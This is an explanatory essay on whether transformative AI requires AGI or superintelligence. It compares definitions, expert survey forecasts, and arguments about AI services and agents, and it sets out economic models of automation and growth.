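# Does transformative AI require AGI or superintelligence, and when do experts expect them?

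## What do "transformative AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence" mean?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive fields.

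"Transformative AI" describes an AI's effects, while "AGI" and "superintelligence" describe its abilities. Contributors to the online forum LessWrong make this distinction when they describe transformative AI. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of 101 definitions, likewise lists AGI and superintelligence among terms for the form an AI system takes. It has a separate category for terms that describe a system's impact on society, regardless of its cognitive abilities.

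These definitions don't settle whether transformative AI requires AGI or superintelligence, which depends on facts about technology and economics. A machine with few human abilities could transform the economy by greatly speeding up one branch of science, while a machine that matched every human ability could have no such effect because it sat unused in a laboratory.

### Transformative AI

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016). Holden Karnofsky, writing for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether AI could matter on a larger scale than even a policy change worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He chose the agricultural and industrial revolutions as his benchmark because they came to mind as the most significant developments in history. His short definition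 of transformative AI is AI that brings about a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

That leaves a lot to judgment, as Karnofsky admits, so he added a longer definition. AI counts as transformative if it meets any one of these conditions:

- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing some other technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
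- AI systems could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Read literally, the condition about jobs is a threshold of ability, so a system could meet it before any employer had bought the system. Karnofsky says that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other, though he thinks anything that fits the longer one would quite likely fit the shorter. The line between definitions based on effects and those based on abilities is therefore a little blurred, and a date for "transformative AI" can mean somewhat different things depending on which definition the forecaster had in mind.

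Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be less restrictive than AGI or superintelligence. He thought that any AGI or superintelligence would likely meet at least the jobs condition. But AI could be transformative without being either, because it might outperform humans in only a few domains and still have an enormous effect. One of his examples is a system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He said a leap in surveillance might also count, depending on the details.

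### Superintelligence and AGI

Karnofsky uses the definition of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom's earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines it slightly differently, as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields range from science to getting on with other people. A program that surpasses humans only at chess meets neither definition. The earlier definition also doesn't specify how such an intellect would be built.

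According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's work, coined it again in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. It caught on among researchers who thought their field had become too narrow. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes it as a reaction to projects such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Mitchell adds that common definitions dropped physical skills once it became clear how badly machines handled objects. In the same article, the psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that there is no general intelligence for a machine to have, because different problems need different abilities and some of those abilities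 conflict.

Definitions of AGI differ considerably in how much ability they require. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This ties AGI to something an economist could measure, but leaves out abilities that have no clear price.

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which replace a single threshold with a grid of generality and performance. A narrow system has a clearly scoped task, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An "emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled human. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms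 everyone. To qualify for a level, a general system must reach it on most cognitive tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow. A system that is both superhuman and general is called "artificial superintelligence". This is a bit weaker than Bostrom's notion, since a system could qualify by outperforming every human by a small margin.

The grid shows how much definitions of AGI can differ. Morris and colleagues think "competent AGI" best fits most older definitions, but they put OpenAI's definition nearer to "exceptional AGI", which raises the standard from a middling professional to the top 1%. In September 2023, they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "emerging AGI", but those systems are now several generations old. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, credits the framework with making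 generality explicit but says it needs to specify more fully how human percentiles translate into levels. Morris and colleagues also did not fix the list of tasks.

Other researchers have tried to supply the tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and adapts psychologists' tests of human abilities to produce a score from 0% to 100%. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, prefer a profile that reports what share of a human sample a system beats on each of ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. A profile shows severe weaknesses that a single score can hide. Their human sample is a cross-section of adults with at least a secondary education, whereas the 2023 levels compare a system only with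 people who already have the relevant skill, so the newer comparison is easier to pass on specialist work.

Some definitions of AGI are stricter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions from forecasting and industry. One requires a system to match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another is transformative AI, so the list mixes terms for AI's effects with terms for its abilities. A forecast of "AGI by 2030" is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster specifies which definition they are using.

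### The survey terms: HLMI and FAOL

The research group AI Impacts runs the largest surveys of AI researchers, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Its questions use two terms of their own instead of "AGI". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents who had published in leading AI venues.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines" can do every task better than human workers and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Survey respondents date the two decades apart, even though the definitions sound nearly equivalent.

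HLMI in this sense is more demanding than most definitions of AGI. It covers every task, while the definition in OpenAI's charter covers only "most", and it includes physical work, which the DeepMind levels leave out. It also depends on price, so a machine that could do everything a human can but cost ten times a human's wage would not qualify.

An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom set a much lower bar for HLMI, defining it as AI that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Karnofsky quotes this definition. Sarma and colleagues also give it when they discuss the 2023 survey, but that survey's respondents read the stricter one. Comparing HLMI dates across surveys therefore requires checking which definition the respondents saw.

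### How large a change counts as transformative?

People have described AI as "transforming" business, medicine and government for years, usually with something smaller than the industrial revolution in mind. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, try to separate these uses. They argue that transformative changes are all practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo them, however motivated, knowledgeable and well resourced. Trying to get rid of electricity now, for instance, would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, because hospitals and trade depend on it. Transformative changes vary in breadth (how many parts of life they affect) and extremity (how large they are for their time). Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use both to define three levels.

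*Narrowly transformative AI* could bring practically irreversible change to one domain, such as warfare or education. The historical example is nuclear weapons, which permanently changed how great powers weigh their choices in a conflict but left most of daily life and work unchanged.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use *transformative AI* to mean AI that could bring such change to most important aspects of life and society. Their examples of technologies with this kind of effect are electricity and the internal combustion engine. Economists call these general-purpose technologies because they spread through most of the economy and prompt further inventions. A broad rise in productivity would be one sign of this level of change.

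*Radically transformative AI* could change the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. A long-run chart of world output bends sharply at the industrial revolution, and no single later technology has matched that bend. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone know of no single invention that clearly produced a change of this size. Even the steam engine's contribution is disputed, and clusters of technologies seem to have produced the change together. They suggest AI may be unusual because it is a method that yields many technologies.

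Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" for what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call the radical level, one step above what they call "transformative AI". Whether AI that isn't AGI could matter as much as electricity is a different and easier question than whether it could matter as much as the industrial revolution.

Two people who agree on the facts about AI surveillance can still disagree about whether AI is already transformative, until they specify whether they mean narrowly or radically transformative. Both might accept that a well-funded government can already use AI to watch a whole population, that this may permanently weaken citizens' ability to organise against the government, and that output per person and life expectancy have shown no break like that of the industrial revolution. Someone who means narrowly transformative would conclude that AI already qualifies, because policing and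 political dissent may never go back to what they were, while someone who means radically transformative would conclude that it does not, because nothing has happened on the scale Karnofsky described.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

A claim about when AI will arrive can also be unclear about what counts as arrival. Sarma and colleagues divide the process into three stages. *Capability existence* is when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that made it. *Operational deployment* is when widely used products and workflows include that ability. *Societal transformation onset* is when AI begins to have measurable effects, at a significant scale, on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics.

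The gaps between stages can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software can spread faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, so past gaps may not predict future ones. But as long as there is some gap, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

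| Term | What has to be true | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | An intellect greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains | Capability |
| AGI (Morris and colleagues, "competent" level) | A system reaches the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Capability |
| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | Systems outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Capability, with a hint of deployment |
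| HLMI and FAOL (Grace and colleagues) | Machines could do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply | Capability |
| Transformative AI (Karnofsky, jobs condition) | AI could do most of the work of 2016 at about human cost | Capability |
| Transformative AI (Karnofsky, short definition) | AI brings about a transition like the industrial revolution | Societal transformation |

Morris and colleagues object that OpenAI's wording implies deployment, since a system has to be at work before anyone can see its economic value. They hold that AGI should depend on a system's potential and not on its use, because laws or public unease might keep a capable system off the market. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, but the text that respondents saw includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", as does the HLMI question. FAOL and HLMI therefore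 both belong to the capability stage, even if some respondents may have answered as though FAOL meant adoption.

Only Karnofsky's short definition falls squarely in the last stage, and it belongs well past the start. A measurable effect on productivity would be enough for the "onset" that Sarma and colleagues describe, but a new industrial revolution would take much more.

### How to read a forecast spread over years

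Careful forecasters usually give, for each future year, the probability that the event will have happened by then, rather than a single date. This probability can only stay level or rise over time. The median is the year when it reaches 50%, meaning the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen by that year as to happen later or never.

To build such a curve, Grace and colleagues collected three points from each respondent. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the number of years. The other half received fixed numbers of years and supplied the probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's points. They then averaged the curves year by year, so that with *n* respondents the combined probability for year *t* is

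F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

An average of this kind may not match anyone's view. If one researcher gives a 90% chance by 2035 and another gives 10%, the average is 50%.

The combined forecast for HLMI in the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, assuming science continues without major disruption. Reporting this as "researchers expect human-level AI in 2047" leaves out the 10% chance by 2027 and the 50% chance that HLMI comes after 2047 or not at all. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting two points on the curve instead of the median alone. Its example, which pools the questions about tasks and occupations, gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

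Charts of these surveys often also show a shaded band around the combined curve, which is easy to mistake for a measure of how much respondents disagree. The band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because many more people answered, which made the estimate of the average opinion more precise, even though respondents disagreed as much as before.

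## Could narrow or uneven AI transform society?

AI might transform society without AGI in at least three ways. Many specialised systems might together do most of the work that people do. AI might automate science and technology, and the resulting discoveries would change the rest of society. Or systems with a few strong abilities might change war, surveillance or persuasion despite being poor at most other things.

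Convergence Analysis, a group that studies extreme risks from AI, gives four scenarios in its post *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk*. In the first, AI automates a large share of current tasks and causes mass unemployment. In the second, narrow AI revolutionises the production and distribution of energy, which ends scarcity and poverty. In the third, a totalitarian state uses AI to defeat its rivals and stay in power. In the fourth, a malicious actor uses AI to develop and spread a virus that kills nearly everyone.

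Each scenario is described in a single sentence, with no account of how it would come about. Convergence Analysis also claims only that the scenarios don't require superintelligence or a *high* level of AGI, meaning the top two of Google DeepMind's levels, where a system outperforms at least 99% of skilled people. They could still require "competent" AGI, which the group thinks would likely be enough for transformative AI. A case that AI could transform society without any AGI would need more detail.

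### Many services in place of one general system

The most detailed proposal is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), which Eric Drexler described in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler starts from the purpose of AI systems, which is to provide services such as translation, image recognition and internet search. He objects to the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals.

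*The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), a workshop talk, argues that AI systems are products of research and development that perform tasks, and that over time they will perform more of the tasks people do now. Research and development also consists of tasks, so the talk concludes that AI will gradually take over that work too, including building new AI systems. Eventually, anyone who needs help with a new task will be able to order a system that does it. The collection of services is "comprehensive" because one of them is the development of further services.

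No single service needs every ability. A translation system might draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its job would still be to turn one text into another. It also would not need to learn a new kind of work, since a separate development service could improve it between versions. Drexler thinks that people confuse learning with competence because humans use the same brain to learn tasks and to perform them. Developers of self-driving cars can already separate the two by pooling the experience of a fleet, training a better driving system centrally and sending it to every car.

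If CAIS covered most work, it could reach the radical level of transformation, comparable to the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think this level would probably come from AI that can perform the majority of economically relevant tasks, whether it is one human-level system or many separate services. A smaller collection of services that covered only a good part of office work might have an effect closer to that of electricity.

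Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubted many of Drexler's conclusions but was broadly sympathetic to the idea that AI services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. He suggested that a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding the law as a human lawyer does. If the same happened in most professions, society could change massively.

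Specialised systems would also have to work together. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a 2025 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes how a group of AI agents (systems that can take actions as well as answer questions) might produce a financial analysis that none of them could produce alone. One agent divides up the job. Another searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to look for trends. The first then assembles the report. The paper uses the term "patchwork AGI" for a network that can do this across enough kinds of work.

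Better coordination alone might even create new abilities. In the mathematical model of *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), cleaner communication and better routing of tasks can tip a group of agents into system-wide coordination, even though no individual agent has improved. But the agents' own abilities still limit the group, since crude agents can sustain a coder and a reviewer but not a whole organisation. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that the components of CAIS would have to be fairly capable themselves.

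### Automating science and technology

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky imagines AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He calls it PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". It could be one system or a collection of systems. Karnofsky doesn't think AGI is necessary for this century to be the most important in history, because something narrower, as PASTA might be, would be "plenty for that".

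Karnofsky argues that new technology depends on people having ideas, and the human population grows slowly. Computers help, but people still have to do part of the work, so the number of people limits the pace. If AI could do all the work, anyone with enough hardware could copy the AI researchers. Some of their ideas would make further copies cheaper or better, and those copies would have more ideas. He thinks this loop could cause an explosion of progress even if PASTA were only as good as humans at making more PASTA.

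Karnofsky also sketches how developers might build it. They could train different systems to write papers, design manufacturing processes and criticise other systems' designs, then train "manager" systems to allocate the work. Other systems could act as judges. For example, one might learn to recognise original papers from how later researchers cited them. Its judgments could then help train another system to judge new papers from their contents and the earlier literature. Companies might build many systems for their own commercial reasons until some set of them could do everything in research that used to require a human. He doesn't expect all this to come from one deliberate project.

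PASTA's purpose is narrower than its abilities would be. It wouldn't have to run a restaurant or comfort a patient. But researchers read, plan, argue, manage one another and deal with broken equipment, and PASTA would have to do nearly all of that. Karnofsky suggests that the systems might acquire generic human abilities along the way, such as learning from a textbook or brainstorming solutions to a problem. A system with all these abilities would probably meet some of the looser definitions of AGI.

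A weaker version of PASTA that automated only part of research would be easier to call narrow. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that AI might speed up science on the scale of the industrial revolution by automating "substantive parts" of the scientific process. The energy scenario from Convergence Analysis is narrower still, since it involves only one area of technology. But the people doing the remaining work could still hold up progress, which is how Karnofsky explains why today's computers haven't set off the loop. Full PASTA could plausibly reach the radical level, while AI that improved only some steps of research, or a single technology such as energy, looks more likely to reach the level of electricity.

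### War, surveillance and persuasion

The least demanding way for AI to transform society is to change a few sensitive parts of it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that wider use of the AI that existed when they wrote could be narrowly transformative. Besides surveillance, they point to drone swarms that select and attack targets, which could change war as nuclear weapons did. Both kinds of system need good perception and quick decisions within one domain, but they can be useless outside it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that whether surveillance proves transformative depends more on politics than on technology.

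There is less evidence on persuasion. Drexler points out that companies already use AI to make games more addictive and to tune messages for their appeal, regardless of truth. This relies on predicting what will hold someone's attention or win their agreement. He expects that stronger systems will have enormous scope to please the people they harm, and that competition may favour those with perversely appealing messages. This could do lasting damage to politics and public debate. But Drexler doesn't estimate how large the damage could be, and it is hard to place persuasion above the narrow level on this evidence.

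The precedent of nuclear weapons suggests that none of these would go further, because nuclear weapons transformed war without leading, at least directly, to technologies that transformed the rest of life. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concede that others might see much wider effects if surveillance entrenched authoritarian government or autonomous weapons led to an unprecedented war between great powers. Their definition of the radical level also includes the reversal of social trends that people had thought practically irreversible. A virus that killed nearly everyone would certainly qualify, as might a dictatorship that defeated all its rivals and could never fall.

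The virus scenario is also the hardest to classify as narrow or broad AI. Designing a pathogen is a specialised task, but someone would also have to make and spread it without getting caught. A narrow system might be enough if skilled people did that part, but an AI that had to make up for people's lack of skill would need a much wider range of abilities.

### Is a complete set of services just AGI by another name?

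Drexler agrees with critics of CAIS that a collection of services able to do all work would be general in every way that matters. He meant the "C" in CAIS to be equivalent to the "G" in AGI, and he says that anyone who thinks an AGI agent could provide something beyond CAIS has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, perhaps as unworkable. But he denies that general ability has to belong to a single, self-directed agent.

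Whether CAIS counts as transformation without AGI therefore depends on whether AGI has to be a single system. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "systems", in the plural, and the survey definition of HLMI refers to "unaided machines". A large enough collection of services could satisfy both, so under these definitions CAIS would be a way of reaching AGI rather than an alternative to it. A researcher who gives a date for HLMI also isn't necessarily predicting a single general machine.

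The objection is much less persuasive against a collection that covers half of all work. Such a collection would meet neither definition, but it could still affect more of the economy than most earlier technologies did. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that human specialists might fill the gaps in a network of agents, for example by doing the physical work, while the agents set the objectives and coordinate everything else. They consider this a patchwork AGI only in a weaker sense.

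Ngo also objects, more practically, that many complex tasks don't divide neatly into parts. While writing his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it often and draw on wide background knowledge. He couldn't see how a service that understood ideas would pass all this to a service that wrote essays. People use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services needed the same faculties, Ngo argued, combining them in one system would probably be more efficient.

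On this point, large language models have turned out closer to what Ngo expected. The same model can translate a letter, write a program and summarise a contract, whereas Drexler's 2019 report mostly describes separate systems for separate jobs. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler puts more weight on how developers use the models, saying that they increasingly combine several models and tools and organise the work around bounded tasks. He compares this to an institution that can send a spacecraft to the Moon even though nobody in it understands the whole project.

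Both seem to have been partly right. The components are far more general than those in Drexler's report, but firms still often arrange them as services. CAIS is therefore a reasonable description of how AI might spread through the economy, but a weaker example of what *narrow* AI could do than it seemed in 2019.

### Would general agents outcompete narrow tools?

Another objection is that narrow tools might work but wouldn't last, because more capable and independent systems would replace them. The best-known version comes from the writer Gwern Branwen, whose essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* distinguishes tools, which supply information for people to act on, from agents, which act on their own. Google Maps is a tool when it suggests a route, while a self-driving car that follows the route is an agent.

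Gwern's first argument is economic. Suppose a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading program takes to make a decision. However fast the program becomes, the whole process can never run more than twice as fast as before, and competitors without a supervisor will beat it. The supervisor may also start to make decisions worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly chose between moves the programs suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly help by preparing openings.

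The other argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can learn more efficiently by choosing which data to learn from, how long to spend on a question and which experiment to run next. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always behave exactly like a tool by declining to act. As Gwern acknowledges, this assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

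Regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents or even stop it in some places, but Gwern thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there. AI companies seem to be responding. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the labs are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

Much of this is persuasive, but it is mainly an argument about agents, and an agent can be narrow. A program that trades shares without human approval is an agent, and so is a drone that picks its own targets. CAIS also allows agents, provided their tasks have limits. Drexler even expects people to build self-directed AGI agents unless someone actively prevents it, because so many people want to. He argues only that they would add little of value to what a comprehensive set of services could already do.

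Gwern's argument needs an extra premise, such as Ngo's claim that one unified system would be more efficient, to show that *general* agents would win. Tomašev and colleagues give cost as a reason for doubt. The most capable models are too expensive for the vast majority of tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, specialised ones might still cost slightly less.

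Drexler and Ngo also disagree about how much control people would give up. Drexler thinks speed gives armies and traders a strong reason to automate tactical decisions. He sees a much weaker reason to automate strategic decisions, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can evaluate an AI's advice before they follow it. Ngo replies that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on the AI's advice.

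Transformation might not have to wait for general agents, even if Ngo is right that unified agents will eventually overtake collections of services. He also thinks that services could displace people from most cognitive jobs first. A technology can transform society before something better replaces it, as the steam engine did.

### Broad but unreliable systems

When Drexler wrote his report, "narrow AI" usually meant a system such as an image classifier or a chess program. The language models of 2025 and 2026 are broader, but their abilities are uneven. Tomašev and colleagues call them patchy because the same model can solve PhD-level problems but make embarrassing mistakes on easier ones.

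*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT FutureTech, measured how well such models do ordinary work. The researchers started with the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select tasks where a language model might cut the time a worker needs by at least 10%, and tested 6,648 of them. They collected 12,078 realistic examples, one or two for most tasks, and gave each to five models from a pool of 41. Workers with relevant experience scored the responses from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would view them, making more than 60,000 evaluations in total. A score of 7 or more meant that the manager could use the response without edits.

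| Standard, with no edits needed | Responses that met it, all models | Projected success of leading models in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient (7 or more) | 60.0% | 88–97% |
| At least as good as an average worker (8 or more) | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker (9) | 27.0% | 78–91% |

The title of the study refers to two ways in which AI might improve. In a "crashing wave", models go from almost always failing at some group of tasks to almost always succeeding within a short time. In a "rising tide", they get better at nearly everything more gradually. To find out which was happening, Mertens and colleagues looked at how success depends on *T*, the time a person would need for the task:

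log-odds of success = α + β log₁₀(*T*)

β is the change in the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) when a task takes ten times as long. If β is strongly negative, success drops sharply beyond a certain task length, and each new generation of models suddenly masters a new band of longer tasks. Mertens and colleagues estimated β at only −0.27, which means that a tenfold increase in task length would lower a 60% success rate to about 53%. When they reanalysed data from an earlier study by the research organisation METR, which used mostly software and research tasks, β was −1.08, which would lower the 60% to about 34%. They think the most likely explanation is that the two studies used different kinds of task, so AI may still advance in waves in some fields.

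Improvement across a broad range of tasks can still be fast. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, leading models' success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from 60% to more than 70%, by the minimal standard. The gains were similar on short and long tasks. The 2030 projections assume that this pace continues, and Mertens and colleagues treat them as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. But the newest models in the study date from 2025, so the success rates in the table are out of date for the systems of late 2026.

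The study leaves out much of human work. It excludes purely physical tasks, and each prompt contained all the information the model needed, whereas a worker often has to find it in files or get it from colleagues. The researchers also asked for answers of no more than 700 words. Even under these conditions, the leading models never reached 80% success during the study period on tasks that would take a person more than about five minutes.

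These results make it hard to draw a sharp line between narrow and general AI. Average success by job family ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study tested only tasks with a substantial written component. The models were neither useless nor close to perfect in any of the 22 families. If AGI means matching an average worker on most of these tasks, the pooled models fall just short, at 49.7%. They pass if the work only has to be usable, and fall well short if it has to be better than an average worker's. A small improvement could move the models past one of these thresholds without much changing what an employer could do with them.

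Mertens and colleagues think that jobs combining written work with other tasks may be reorganised rather than disappear, with AI doing some of the written work and people keeping the physical and interpersonal tasks. Wages could rise or fall, depending on which tasks AI takes over and how much expertise those tasks require.

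## How much of human work must AI do before growth changes greatly?

The economic argument for generality is that when AI makes some tasks nearly free, the tasks it doesn't do become bottlenecks that limit total output. Suppose design and paperwork make up a fifth of the work of building a house, and AI makes both free and instant. A firm could then plan a million houses a day, but it would still finish only as many as its bricklayers and electricians could build.

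Economists also call bottlenecks "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of an article by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, gives computing as a precedent. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has still grown at about 2% a year, its average since 1870.

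### A model of tasks and bottlenecks

A small model shows how much bottlenecks matter. Imagine an economy that makes one product by carrying out *N* tasks, all equally important, with the same number of workers on each. If *x₁* is the amount of the first task, *x₂* the amount of the second and so on, output is

Y = [(x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + x_N^ρ) / N]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily firms can use more of one task in place of another. If a task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, firms use about σ% more of it relative to the other. Plenty of one task can make up for a lack of another when σ is above 1, but not when σ is below 1, where ρ is negative. As σ approaches 0, production requires tasks in fixed proportions. For example, a car needs one engine and four wheels, so extra wheels don't help a factory that has run out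 of engines.

Now let AI take over a share *f* of the tasks at negligible cost, with σ below 1:

1. At the start, each task gets one unit of labour, so every *x* is 1 and output is 1.
2. AI supplies unlimited amounts of the automated tasks. Because ρ is negative, x^ρ shrinks to zero as *x* grows, so these tasks drop out of the sum. They no longer hold anything back.
3. The displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, which make up a share 1 − f of the total. Each of these now gets 1/(1 − f) units of labour.
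4. Output becomes [(1 − f) × (1/(1 − f))^ρ]^(1/ρ), which simplifies to (1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ)).

The last expression is the factor by which output rises. Moving the workers multiplies output by 1/(1 − f), and removing the bottlenecks multiplies it again by (1 − f)^(−σ/(1−σ)). If the displaced workers stop working instead, only the second factor applies.

| Share of tasks automated | σ close to 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, and nobody moves |
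|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 7.2 |

If σ is close to 0, AI that automated half of all work over 20 years would double output. That is growth of about 3.5% a year, which would be a long boom. Automating 90% of work over the same period would raise output tenfold, or about 12% a year. At 2% a year, a tenfold rise takes 116 years, so this could reasonably count as another industrial revolution.

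### Why partial automation gives a one-off gain

The table shows changes in the *level* of output. If AI takes over half of all tasks and then stops improving, output doubles (with σ close to 0) and the extra growth ends. Each further doubling requires AI to take over half of the remaining tasks. Going from 90% to 99% therefore raises output by the same factor, ten, as going from zero to 90%.

Growth therefore depends on how fast the remaining work shrinks. If AI automates a small share *x* of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about x/(1 − σ) a year. With σ at 0.3, annual growth of 2% requires automating 1.4% of the remaining tasks each year, growth of 10% requires 6.5%, and growth of 30% requires 17%. Automating 17% a year for a decade would remove 84% of the work that people do today.

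This also explains how extensive automation can coincide with steady growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people shrank by about 1.7% a year. With σ at 0.3, the formula gives growth of about 2.5% a year, close to the 2.3% they find for labour productivity, adjusted for labour's share of income. The match is encouraging, but the automation figures are shaky because Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a step they call "heroic".

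Full automation differs from partial automation because labour no longer limits production, which is why the formula gives infinite output as *f* approaches 1. Machines become the limit instead, but an economy can use its output to build more machines, which then produce more output. If even 5% of tasks always need a person, this loop eventually stalls. Jones and Tonetti show that growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they assume is 0.5% a year. Their examples of work that people will probably do for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

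Most of those examples involve physical as well as cognitive work. If cognitive work is half of all work and AI does all of it but no physical work, *f* stops at 0.5. Output then doubles if σ is near 0 and quadruples if σ is 0.5, which is growth of between 3.5% and 7% a year over two decades. Perhaps no earlier general-purpose technology produced so large a gain so quickly, but that growth wouldn't last without robots. Sustained rapid growth requires AI that can also do physical tasks, which most definitions of AGI leave out. This is closer to the full automation of labor (FAOL) in the surveys of AI researchers.

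### How easily can the economy work around a bottleneck?

Much depends on σ, which nobody has measured directly for AI. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ must be lower, because when machines get cheaper, firms can also give them new tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the underlying tasks are.

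They also point to spending on computers. If tasks substituted easily for one another, firms would spend a growing share of their money on computing as it got cheaper. The share of American business income that went to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that its share shrank even though firms used far more of it, as one would expect with σ below 1.

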